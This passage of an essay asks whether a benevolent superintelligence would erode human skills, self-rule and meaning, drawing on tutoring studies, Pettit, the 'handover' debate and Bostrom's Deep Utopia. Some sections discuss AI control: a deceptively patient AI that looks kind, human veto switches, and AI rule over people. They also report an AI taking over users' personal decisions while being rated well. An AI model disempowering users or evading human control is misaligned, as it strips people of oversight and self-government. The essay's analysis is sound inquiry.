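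Restricting help doesn't always improve learning. The economists Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study textbook material for a test that rewarded good performance. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook. Those who could use the tutor from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who first had to read alone for ten minutes. However, in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested more than 6,000 middle-school students a week after they had practised with or without AI. The most encouraging results came from combining AI with software that kept students on a topic until they had mastered it, and even these were only marginally significant.

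Present AI can therefore weaken or strengthen a skill, depending on whether people use it to avoid the work or to do more of it. A superintelligence could be a better teacher than any of these tutors, but most of the students in these trials had to attend their courses and knew they would be tested. The Turkish students also had an exam coming, and those with ordinary GPT-4 still fell behind. If people could live well without having to pass anything, they would have even less reason to work through a lesson instead of asking for the answer, however good the teacher was.

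### Long division and deciding what to want

Someone who has forgotten long division but owns a calculator can still work out how to split a bill, and has more time for other things. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make the same point about sailors who have satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need that skill to see the world accurately, to judge the world by their own values, or to act on those values.

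Losing the ability to decide what to pursue would be more serious than losing practical skills. Suppose a woman has asked an AI about every important choice since childhood, and now cannot tell whether she wants to stay married without asking it. A better AI could give her better advice, but if her happiness depends partly on what she wants, the AI needs her to have wants of her own. If it supplies the wish and then fulfils it, she has contributed very little to her own life. People might still need the ability to decide what they want even when the help is perfect.

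Nobody forms their aims entirely alone. Children borrow theirs from parents, and adults get them from friends, novels and religions. Where the aims came from matters less than whether the person can later revise them. A man who became a dentist because his father wanted him to can discover at forty that he hates the work. Someone who could no longer make such a discovery without being told would have lost more than he has.

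Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They had another copy of Claude rate each conversation for its potential to disempower the user. In the severe cases, users systematically handed over their moral judgments or let the AI make many of their decisions. Each pattern appeared in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. When the researchers also counted moderate cases and conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development.

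Some of these users asked the AI to write romantic messages, sent them as written, and came back for the next one. The AI sometimes told them how many hours to wait before replying. A few users later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". But in a separate sample of user-rated conversations, the ones with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of regretting that they had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its judgments, but still above average when users had come to believe something false.

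The researchers saw only single conversations, so this doesn't prove that the users were losing the ability to decide. Someone who wants help with one difficult message may write the next ten without it. The people who leave ratings may also be unusual. But if handing over judgment felt bad at the time, the ratings should have been lower. An AI that measured its success by whether people were pleased could therefore miss a loss of this ability.

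### Where the saved effort goes

A more hopeful view is that people who no longer have to do easy things will move on to harder ones. An engineer with a calculator, for example, can spend more time designing a bridge and less doing arithmetic. In his laws of fun, Yudkowsky recommends removing low-quality drudgery to make room for high-quality challenge.

This is right about many tools, provided that people learn what the harder task requires. The engineer learned arithmetic before leaving it to the calculator. Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never understands fractions can't go on to algebra, so an AI that does the fractions may also keep the child from learning algebra. The engineer still had a job because the calculator could not design the bridge, but a superintelligence could design it better than she could, and would also be better at whatever she turned to next. She might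 still choose to design bridges because she loved the work, but she would no longer need to learn how for them to get built.

None of these studies shows how people would use the effort they save over a lifetime. Liu and colleagues gave participants nothing harder to move on to, and set the final problems immediately after sessions of about fifteen minutes. Even in the two-year Tennessee trial, students spent most of their day in ordinary lessons. Nobody has yet grown up with an AI that could do everything better than their parents and teachers. A child who never acquires a skill may not know there was anything to learn, while an adult whose skill fades can at least remember having had it.

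These experiments also measure what people can do after the AI is gone, like Vashti when the Machine stopped, but a benevolent AI would presumably stay. To find out whether people were still forming their own aims, researchers would have to follow them for years while they had all the help they wanted, and see whether they ever changed their minds about something important before the AI suggested it.

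## Living under a kind ruler that could overrule everyone

People might keep their skills, form their own aims and get results that depend on what they do, and still be like the farmer who keeps his land because a mild king lets him. They would run their own lives but have no final say over their society. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, feared something similar. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he tried to describe a new kind of oppression that might arise in democracies, and said the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit it.

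Tocqueville pictured a crowd of equal citizens, each absorbed in family and small pleasures, under an immense "tutelary" power that acts as their guardian. This power is absolute but mild, and it keeps people safe, foresees their needs and manages their main affairs. It rarely forces anyone to act, and it softens and guides their wills instead of breaking them. He said it would resemble a parent's authority if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them children forever.

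Tocqueville thought elections would not cure this dependence. Citizens would leave it just long enough to choose a master, and people who had lost the habit of governing themselves would choose badly. An AI could help people keep that habit by letting them run things such as schools, parks and local taxes. But it would still have absolute power over them, even if it never did anything they disliked.

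### The slave with a kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit explains what might be wrong with power that nobody abuses. He thinks a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes is still unfree, because he does everything with his master's permission. On the view that freedom is *non-interference*, people are free as long as nobody blocks or coerces them, so this slave is as free as his neighbours. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known modern defender of this view, accepted that a liberal-minded despot could allow his subjects a great deal of liberty.

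Pettit therefore defines freedom as *non-domination*. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces them to take account of the other's interests and opinions. Someone can also interfere without dominating. In one of Pettit's later examples, you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell her to return it only at a day's notice. When she refuses to return it tonight, she interferes with you, but on terms you set, and you can end the arrangement tomorrow.

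A superintelligence might be able to stop any person, parliament or army, but always let people have their way. On the non-interference view, nobody would have lost any freedom. On Pettit's view, everyone may have lost it, because even a vote in parliament would take effect only if the AI allowed it. The unused safety net took away people's control over a result, whereas here results would still depend on what people do, but only with the AI's permission.

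Pettit argues that permission is not enough to make someone free, since a prisoner cannot become free by charming the guard into leaving the door open. People under a master's power watch his moods and flatter him. This describes slavery and many marriages well, but it fits a benevolent superintelligence badly, because nobody would need to flatter a ruler whose kindness did not vary with its mood.

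### Could an incorruptible ruler dominate anyone?

A kind master may fall into debt and sell his slaves, or die and leave them to a cruel son. Suppose instead that the AI's concern for people could not change. The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagined a gentle giant who is strong enough to rule the nearby villagers but prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer holds that the giant's strength does not make the villagers unfree if there is practically no chance of him interfering with them.

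Pettit cannot reply that strength alone is enough for domination, because any ten of your neighbours could overpower you together, and on that view nobody has ever been free. Domination also requires that the strong be unchecked. Courts, elections and rivals restrain a president. An AI whose makers had bound it to people's interests so firmly that it could never act against them would be more tightly restrained than any president.

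This seems to mean that the AI does not dominate people, as the 1997 book defines domination, provided that it also takes account of their opinions about their own interests. Williamson's humanoids were bound to their inventor's idea of what was good for people. But in *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit asks whether the people subject to a power control it, and an AI can be perfectly reliable without being under anyone's control.

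A perfectly bound AI may remove domination without restoring self-government. People living under it would be like citizens of a country whose founders wrote excellent laws two centuries ago and made them impossible to amend. No official can act on a whim, so the citizens have no master to fear, but they don't govern themselves either. The AI's designers would be in the position of the founders, but if a few of them could still change its goals, they would be everybody's masters.

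People would also need to know that the AI was constrained, and its behavior might not tell them, because an AI that was biding its time might behave exactly like a kind one. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

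### Why people might accept it anyway

Human governments killed tens of millions of their own subjects in the twentieth century and built enough nuclear weapons to destroy most cities. An AI that no army could defeat could stop governments from doing either. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists had found how to make a nuclear bomb at home from a few common materials. Some angry person would eventually build one, so civilization could survive only if somebody watched everyone very closely. Most people wouldn't trust a police force with that job, but they might trust a benevolent AI.

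The AI could also decide cases more fairly. An overworked official might skim a widow's pension appeal but spend an hour on one from the minister's nephew, while an AI could read both in full and apply the same standard. It could also protect workers from their employers and wives from violent husbands. So even someone who worries about domination might accept the exchange, since people would have one master who doesn't interfere instead of many who do. But people can leave an employer, divorce a husband and vote out a minister, whereas they would have no way to escape the AI.

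Scott Alexander, an essayist whom many AI researchers read, defended the exchange in *Against Against Handover* (2026). Michael Parekh (2026) summarizes the position in *AI*. *Successionists* want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humanity's expense, while *handoverists* put human interests first and think well-designed AIs might serve those interests best if they were in charge. Alexander would be willing to tell a godlike AI to "arrange the world as you see fit" if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully on their side.

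Those who accept this argument can add that most people hardly govern themselves now. In a country of fifty million voters, one person's vote almost never changes who wins, so an individual would lose very little influence if the AI took over. But besides this small influence, a voter has an equal share in a decision that nobody can overrule. Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines while it was an American possession, said he would rather have the country run like hell by Filipinos than like heaven by Americans. Filipinos had good reasons to doubt that American rule would be heaven, so his remark cannot show how people would feel about a ruler who was benevolent. It does show that a politician could expect an audience to understand why someone might prefer bad self-government to good government by outsiders.

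### Mothers and babies

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, proposed that developers give AIs something like a maternal instinct. He thought that trying to keep AI submissive would fail because it would be much cleverer than the people giving it orders. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to create such an instinct, but argued that a caring AI would not want to remove it because it would not want people to die.

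Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN this was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and agency, and said nobody should have to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He wanted to build AIs that could only carry out objectives people had given them, within built-in limits that included empathy and submission to humans.

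Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother and people to her baby explains why a strong AI might look after weak people, but "control" overstates the baby's influence. When a baby cries, its mother feeds it, but she still decides where the family lives and when the baby goes to bed. A good mother also wants her children to stop needing her one day, a wish Tocqueville found missing in his tutelary power. An AI with that wish would eventually have to give people back the final say. But Hinton wants AI to be like a mother because he expects it to be far cleverer than people, and if it stays that way, it may never judge them ready to have the final say.

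### The dispute over handover

The argument about kind AI rulers reached national newspapers and governments in the autumn of 2026. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that during three weeks in San Francisco she often heard people describe rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better possible outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told her that he did not prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under such rule, or when most of humanity would be asked to agree to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

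Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of people working on AI safety support some kind of handover, but the figure comes from conversations rather than a survey and may be well off. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) cites a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, who did not find the AI industry's utopias attractive. An earlier essay, *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026), argues that promises of medical cures cannot calm people who fear losing control over their lives. People can want the cures and still object to the ruler, just as Quezon could have welcomed American doctors while opposing American rule.

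The AI companies deny that they are planning a handover. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, urged an audience at Harvard to reject what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. He thought people accepted this because it seemed inevitable, not because they considered it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). When Axios reported that many people at Anthropic wanted to give superintelligent AIs some decision-making power, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, quotes his reply that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe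 him*, thinks that Amodei's writings and the plainer statements of other Anthropic leaders contradict his denial.

Whether the executives have an alternative matters more than what they believe. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds every proposed alternative either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence at all. He discusses a proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using trusted AIs to monitor the others. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would restrict the AI's power, whereas Hinton would rely on its kindness. But a weaker AI would also be less able to protect people from tyrants and home-made bombs.

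On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four principles. The first is that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham added that elected governments should shape AI's future. Earlier that month, Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen and, according to China's account, called for AI to stay under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules.

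A superintelligence that obeyed a dictator would be under human control, but the dictator's subjects would have less say than they would under a kind AI that listened to them. If the aim is self-government, the elected governments that Burnham mentions are therefore essential.

### What a veto is worth

A government might try to keep the final say by requiring an elected assembly to approve everything the AI does. Suppose the AI submits a thousand plans a year, each as long as an encyclopedia, and the members would reject ten of them if they understood them. Because they don't, they can only guess. If they veto fifty plans a year at random, they will on average stop one bad plan every two years and about fifty good ones every year. After a few years, sensible members would approve everything, because although they could still legally reject any plan, they would have no reason to reject one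 rather than another.

Even when the members understand a plan, a veto gives them less control than it seems to. Suppose most citizens want to plant trees on 20% of the country's farmland, and they dislike a plan more the further it is from 20%. If rejecting the AI's plan means planting nothing, they will prefer any plan below 40% to rejecting it. An assembly that could amend the plan would choose 20%, but if the AI thinks 39% would be best for them, it can propose 39% and win the vote. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described this advantage in 1978, using the example of officials who propose budgets that voters can only accept or reject.

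It may be unfair to demand that people understand what they approve. Patients agree to operations they could not perform, and voters vote out governments over rising prices without knowing any economics. They judge by results or ask another expert. But voters can judge only the results they notice in time, and a plan might do irreversible harm a century later. Another AI could explain the risks, but the assembly would then have to decide which AI to trust.

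People could keep more control by choosing the aims. They don't need to understand hydrology to choose keeping a valley over getting cheaper water from a reservoir. If an AI set out the options honestly, let people add their own and carried out their choice, they would have a larger part in governing than if they could only vote yes or no on finished plans. They would still depend on the AI to tell them accurately what each option would do.

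They would also need to be able to change their minds about the whole arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count humanity as permanently disempowered if it loses both meaningful influence over its long-term future and any realistic way to regain it, even if everyone remains prosperous. Delegating decisions to an AI need not lead to this if people keep effective decision rights and can replace the system. But even a majority's free vote for an AI ruler could permanently disempower humanity if it could never be reversed, because the voters' grandchildren would have no say in who governed them.

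If the AI obeys the assembly only because it is kind, the assembly is like Pettit's slave, whose master also accepts the slave's refusals. People would have a veto of their own only if they could stop the AI without its consent, for example with a switch it could not disable. Somebody would have to guard the switch, and a tyrant who seized it could turn off the AI and with it people's protection against tyrants.

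## When nothing depends on human effort, and whether games can replace it

Even if people could stop the AI whenever they liked, they might have nothing useful left to do. A rich man who splits logs for a house with no fireplace is free to do as he likes, but he has no use for the firewood because the house is already warm. A superintelligence could put nearly everybody in the same position. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) asks what people would live for then, assuming that the AI is safe and that people have made good use of it. The book takes the form of a week of lectures by a fictional older version of Bostrom.

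### How an activity loses its reasons

Most people who worry about this worry about jobs. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2026) writes that roughly once a week since ChatGPT came out, he has had a fit of dread at the thought that everyone may soon lose their job. Bostrom calls the loss of paid work *shallow redundancy*. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers it a relatively superficial problem, which a good leisure culture could solve by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. *Deep redundancy* is worse, because it makes effort unnecessary outside work too.

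Suppose Ruth translates Portuguese contracts for a living, and an AI starts doing it better for free. She no longer needs Portuguese to pay the rent, but she has other reasons to keep it up. She wants to talk to her husband's grandmother in Porto, she has heard that languages keep the brain young, and she would like to know Portuguese well enough to read its poets. If she has another income, she may well study more than before.

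Deep redundancy takes away these other reasons. An earpiece translates the grandmother well, including her jokes. Nanobots look after Ruth's brain while she sleeps, much as Bostrom imagines them exercising people's muscles. Her wish to know the language herself is the last reason to disappear. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says that to download a skill, a machine would have to read millions, billions or trillions of synapses, work out what they encode, find changes that would add the new knowledge without spoiling the old or altering the person's character too much, and then physically make those changes. He thinks this would take a mature superintelligence, and that until one exists the best method is still to read, think and talk. Once it exists, Ruth can go from knowing forty words of Portuguese to being fluent overnight.

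Bostrom calls this condition *post-instrumental*, meaning that no practical purpose requires human effort any more. It spoils more leisure than one might expect. A reviewer wrote in Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* that many activities people value for themselves, such as shopping, exercising and learning, owe much of their appeal to their usefulness. Bringing up children is another example. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes Bostrom's suggestion that if a superintelligence could build a perfect substitute parent, you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting."

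Ruth's one remaining reason to learn Portuguese is that she enjoys her evening class. In the final stage, a *plastic* utopia, people can reshape their minds as easily as their surroundings. She could then take just as much pleasure in staring at a wall, feel proud of having learned Portuguese without learning it, or stop wanting to learn it.

Ruth's effort can still be effective. If she turns down the overnight treatment, she will learn Portuguese by working at her verbs, and she won't if she skips her classes. Unlike the million-dollar top-up, Ruth's AI leaves the link between her studying and her fluency intact, but only as long as she refuses the easier way to become fluent. Whether her studying has a point therefore depends on whether it can be reasonable to refuse.

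### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom offers what he calls five rings of defence against futility. One is pleasure, since the AI could make Ruth happier every day than she was on the best day of her old life. Another is rich experience. With a better mind, she might find more in a single Portuguese sonnet than any living critic can. Bostrom isn't sure whether people who lived for a billion years would run out of art, but he thinks some experiences renew themselves. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* quotes a passage in which Bostrom suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be worth no less than one from a century earlier. Pleasure and rich experience might give Ruth a wonderful life, but she would have nothing at stake in it.

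Ruth could also do things for their own sake, such as conjugating verbs because it absorbs her. If she did it badly, she would lose only a pleasant evening. With *artificial purpose*, she gives herself a goal just to have something to aim at, such as translating a long Portuguese epic by Easter without help. She can fail to reach that goal, but it is still one she made up.

The remaining defence is *sociocultural entanglement*, in which the point of doing something depends on other people or on a tradition. Bostrom's examples include caring for someone you love and making a present by hand. If the grandmother in Porto hopes for a letter that Ruth wrote herself, in clumsy Portuguese, an AI can't write it for Ruth.

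Pleasure, rich experience and absorbing activity restore enjoyment. Artificial purpose and entanglement also restore stakes, and those from entanglement are harder to abandon, because Ruth can drop the epic when it bores her but can't make the grandmother stop hoping. Bostrom suggests that the pleasures and beauties of life in his utopia might make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton replies that nobody can tell whether they would without a theory of how to weigh such goods against each other, which Bostrom does not supply.

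### The Grasshopper's game-players

People who lacked other sources of purpose would have to rely heavily on artificial purpose, the kind that games provide. The philosopher Bernard Suits had already examined it in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect from Aesop's fable. Suits argued, against Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the word "game" can be defined. On his definition, a player tries to bring about a particular result using only means that the rules allow. The rules forbid more efficient means, and the player accepts them just because they make the activity possible. A golfer could drop the ball in the hole by hand, but he hits it with a club from four hundred yards away because otherwise there would be no golf. Suits also defined playing a game more briefly as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles."

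By this definition, Ruth's evening class becomes a game once a treatment could give her the language overnight, provided that she refuses it for the sake of the learning. If she refuses because she fears what the treatment might do to her brain, the class is not a game.

In Suits's utopia, machines that respond to people's thoughts supply all material goods, and psychiatry has cured everyone's emotional troubles. Science is finished, and anyone can look up the answers. The Grasshopper concludes that the only thing left to do is play games. A man called Striver would rather build a house by carpentry than have the machines produce one, and a man called Seeker would rather discover a scientific truth than look it up. Both are free to do so, but they are playing games too, because they are passing up an easier method for the sake of the activity.

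At the end of the book the Grasshopper has a vision that troubles him. In it, the Strivers and Seekers decide that if their lives are only games, they are hardly worth living. They convince themselves that hand-built houses are better than the machines' houses and that solved problems need solving again. They persuade their neighbours, denounce the computers as enemies of humanity, and ban them. Eventually everybody thinks that carpentry and science are necessary for survival. If someone convinced these people that they had been playing games all along, they would feel that their lives had amounted to nothing.

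Suits describes people who have forgotten that the machines ever existed as playing games without knowing it, which is hard to reconcile with his own definition. A player has to accept a rule that requires inefficient means for the sake of the activity, and these people accept no such rule. They build houses because they need somewhere to sleep. The vision is alarming instead because some people might prefer a real need to a good game and wreck the utopia to get one. Whether they would be right depends on what a game is worth to someone who knows it is a game.

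Thomas Hurka, a philosopher at Toronto who admires the book, answered in "Games and the Good" (2006) that achievements are valuable partly because they are difficult. Climbing a high mountain is more of an achievement than tying your shoelaces, even if nobody benefits from your reaching the top. A difficult task usually requires a plan with many steps, in which each step serves the next and an early mistake can ruin the rest. Hurka compared carrying out such a plan with understanding a deep scientific theory, which ties together many separate facts. A good game is hard in this way and has a trivial goal, so nearly all of its value lies in the process. He thought this made games an unusually pure example of something good, but his argument does not require the Grasshopper's claim that nothing is better.

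Hurka's account gives Ruth a respectable reason to refuse the treatment. If she spends four years learning Portuguese, she will have achieved something she could not have achieved in her sleep. The account also explains what the AI would take away. A doctor who finds a cure by equally difficult work has everything the game-player has, and patients recover as well. Post-instrumental people could do difficult work and could have the cure, but their work could not be what produced it.

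In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the Irish philosopher John Danaher welcomed the end of paid work because he thinks such work is bad for many people, but he worried that machines would also take over science and the solving of moral problems. He and Sven Nyholm later wrote of an *achievement gap*. If a chemist presses a button and a machine discovers a drug, the drug is valuable, but her part was too small and too easy for her to claim much credit for the discovery.

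Danaher suggests looking for achievement in games, where the results are unimportant enough to leave to people. Players can make a game as hard as they like, and nobody suffers if they lose. He also argues that some of what happens in a game is real. A team captain can show real patience or cowardice, and opponents can become friends for life. People still play chess although computers have long been unbeatable, which suggests he is right that players can still find achievement in games. But the chemist may have gone into medicine because her brother was ill, and getting better at chess would not make up for playing no part in his recovery.

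### Games with no aftermath

Yudkowsky objected instead to a life made up entirely of episodes that have no lasting effect. In *Emotional Involvement* (Yudkowsky, 2009), he observed that saving the world in a computer game feels far less important than helping one real person. Once you put the game away, having saved that world makes no difference to the rest of your life. He did not object to difficulty or competition. Elsewhere in the same series, he wrote that in a race it matters that the other runners are real, that you might lose, and that you run with your own skill and willpower.

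This is true of many solitary games but not all games. Roberto Baggio sent his penalty over the bar in the shoot-out that decided the 1994 World Cup final, and Italians still talk about it. The kick itself mattered no more than a kick in a park, but the miss had lasting consequences because millions of people had decided to care, and Baggio couldn't undo their disappointment by declaring that it was only a game.

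Alexander discusses a scheme from Bostrom's book to produce this effect deliberately. One person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and alters her own brain if necessary to keep the pledge. The climber can then make a real difference to somebody by reaching the top. The first person also does some good by giving the climber a purpose. Alexander finds this gimmicky and sees the World Cup as a more natural version.

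The friend's sadness would be real, so the climb has stakes by the definition used here, but it still seems a poor purpose. A man who breaks his neighbour's window so that she can have the satisfaction of mending it has done her little good, even if she mends it beautifully. The climber would also know that his friend could have been happy without the climb, and in a dangerous storm he might wonder why she hadn't chosen an easier one. Football supporters are in a better position because they didn't start caring about the club to give the players something to do. They care because their fathers took them to matches, or because the club comes from their town.

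Alexander doubts that sport would survive anyway. He imagines a computer that can read a weightlifter's genes and training plan and predict exactly how much he will lift in two years. Only a few people with perfect genes would bother to compete, and one of them would lose because he missed a training session to go to his mother's funeral. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one and win. Because every advantage would be so well understood, the skill would be in arguing about which advantages were fair.

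Forecasts are a smaller problem for games than unequal bodies. If a computer correctly predicts that a man will lift two hundred kilos, he still has to lift them, and in Alexander's own example the gold medal still depends on who trains. The computer's forecast spoils the suspense, but a league could forbid forecasts or agree not to look at them. Sports already limit some physical and technical differences, with weight classes in boxing and engine rules in motor racing. But if anyone could redesign their muscles, players would have to agree on what sort of body to compete with, and would need some way to enforce it.

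Some people want more than a medal to depend on what they do. Alexander liked without reservation only the brief mentions of zones where the AI would not help, so that someone who fell into a crevasse would die. Climbers can already hire a helicopter to the summit of Everest, but most are not tempted because everyone knows it would be cheating. However, a climber lying in a crevasse with a broken leg may scream to be let out of his agreement to go without help. Alexander suggests a safe word, then asks whether zones without one should be legal.

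Such a zone would have stakes, but danger alone doesn't give an activity a purpose. A man who plays Russian roulette risks his life for nothing worth gaining. A climber has a goal in reaching the summit, and fear of falling may help him concentrate, but the risk of death doesn't make anyone better off.

### When nobody needs rescuing

Most people who want their lives to be important want to relieve suffering or stop something terrible from happening, not to excel at sport. A benevolent AI would solve those problems before they could. In *Higher Purpose*, Yudkowsky (2009) considers the worry that altruists would then have nothing to live for.

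Yudkowsky begins by criticizing the common advice that unhappy people should find a good cause that suits their personality. Having a purpose does tend to make people happier, but a useless or harmful cause would presumably work just as well if they believed in it. Someone who takes up a cause to become happier sees other people only as victims to help. He thinks people find a real purpose by noticing a problem and setting out to do something about it, as when someone sees an old woman in the street and realizes that about a hundred thousand people die of old age every day.

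Someone whose life is justified only by rescuing others would lose that justification by succeeding completely, yet can't wish for the victims to last. Yudkowsky imagines that such an altruist would rather step in front of a train. One commenter quoted Greg Egan's story "Border Guards", in which a character admits that there will never be another Gandhi or Mandela and counts this as a loss of a kind, but asks whether any great leader would have condemned humanity to eternal misery to provide a backdrop for heroism.

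Yudkowsky still thought it would be sad if people became so self-absorbed that they no longer needed anything outside themselves to care about. But he called the choice between needing victims to care about and being self-absorbed a false dilemma, since people could still care about their friends and families, or about truth, art and freedom. The problems that would disappear are those so urgent that it doesn't matter who solves them. He sometimes said the purpose of a good superintelligence is to fix every problem for which an immediate solution matters more than a human one. A child's meningitis is clearly such a problem, but a quarrel between two sisters may not be.

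He also told readers that if they wanted to remember saving someone's life, they had better hurry. He knew this fit awkwardly with his contempt for treating causes as decoration, and he defended it as a useful motive, if not a pure one.

Several commenters thought that altruism would just change its form. One said that she enjoyed serving other people and did not need to rescue them from anything. She could be content to sing something simple acceptably and give one other person a moment's pleasure. Her example bears on a dispute in *Deep Utopia* about what makes a life meaningful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom concedes that people in his utopia would fall short of this, and asks why loving and appreciating the good things around them shouldn't be enough.

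He may concede too much. The woman who sings to a friend has produced something of value even though an AI could have sung better, just as the rescuer has who reaches a drowning child before the lifeguard does. But she can't claim that her friend would have had no music without her.

Chapman (2026), who writes about meaning and nihilism, doubts in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* that much meaning would disappear. A *eucatastrophe* is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster. He points out that meanings fade all the time and that others have always replaced them. People forget public controversies that consumed them a few years earlier, and an event that once seemed to define a person's life may come to seem minor. He also thinks that only a minority of people find their work itself meaningful, while many enjoy their coworkers' company. After the AI had taken the jobs, he thinks, people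 could have company without the tedium of work, in a much improved form of village life.

This is a fair answer to Lederman's dread, since losing a dull job is not a tragedy if the friends and the income remain. It is less convincing about deep redundancy. The meanings that replaced the old ones grew up among people who still had to feed, teach and nurse one another. Villages of the past depended on this more than most places, and neighbours had a reason to get on because they brought in each other's harvests. Chapman also says that meaning exists only here and now, and that hope is a bad strategy because it makes people overlook the actual world. Some people do live in an imaginary future, but a man who plants a walnut tree for his granddaughter enjoys something today that makes sense only because of what will happen in twenty years.

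The economist Robin Hanson was more curious about what far more capable creatures would do with such a future than about how a person like Bostrom might spend his time there. He also doubted that its inhabitants would share the values of present-day Western academics. Bostrom says little about honour, victory over enemies or having countless descendants, which people in other societies have badly wanted. Hanson is probably right that values will change, but people alive now may have to decide what sort of future to aim for, and they can only judge it by the values they have. Bostrom also thinks such a future is worth considering because extreme cases can show what our values consist of, as a particle accelerator does with matter.

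### What people could still win or lose

Some results require a particular person to act. If you promise to read to a friend in hospital, an AI could read to him more beautifully, but it couldn't keep your promise. He will think of you differently depending on whether you keep it. Even if the AI erased his memory of the afternoon you failed to come, you would still have let him down. Alexander mentions a case in which the other person is dead. Perhaps your hard-working grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, and only they can do that.

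Relationships work in much the same way. In the interview with Bi, Bostrom describes a robot that replaces a parent and is so similar that nobody notices. The robot might be better at the job, but he thinks something would be lost, because part of what people value is the connection with that particular person. The family could lose that connection without finding out. So if a father is tempted to send the robot to his daughter's birthday, his choice still matters, even if the party would go well without him.

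Contests also keep their stakes, though usually small ones. A superintelligence can beat both players in a village chess match, but it can't settle which of them is better by playing in their place. Discovery loses much more of its stakes. A mathematician could ask the AI not to tell her the proof of a theorem, and finding it herself would be a fine achievement by Hurka's standard. But her proof wouldn't advance mathematics, because the AI already had it. Bostrom thinks ignorance might become a scarce good, and that people who live for centuries might save some mysteries for special occasions, like vintage champagne. They would have the pleasure of finding out, but no one would need them to find the answer.

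The most important choice might be what to value. Suppose Ruth can become someone who loves Portuguese, or someone who loves mountains and has forgotten why languages ever interested her. The AI can tell her in detail what each life would be like. If one is objectively better, the AI may know that too, and then she only has to decide whether to listen. If neither is better, the AI can't find the answer for her, however intelligent it is, and her choice will shape everything she cares about afterwards.

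Groups would face such choices too. Alexander thinks politics might be a source of meaning that Bostrom neglected, since even people with no material problems would have to decide whether to allow a mountain where climbers really die. An assembly debating this would not be playing a game, because some of its members might die on the mountain if it were allowed.

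## Whether far superior minds make human lives less significant

An assembly deciding whether to allow a deadly mountain would be doing something no AI could do in its place. Its members might still feel small, knowing that an AI could plan and argue better than all of them. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined people in this position in his Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012. The Culture is a spacefaring society of humans and machines in which nobody lacks anything. People choose how they look, release drugs from glands in their brains and live for about four hundred years in perfect health. Well-meaning superintelligent AIs called Minds run the large ships and habitats.

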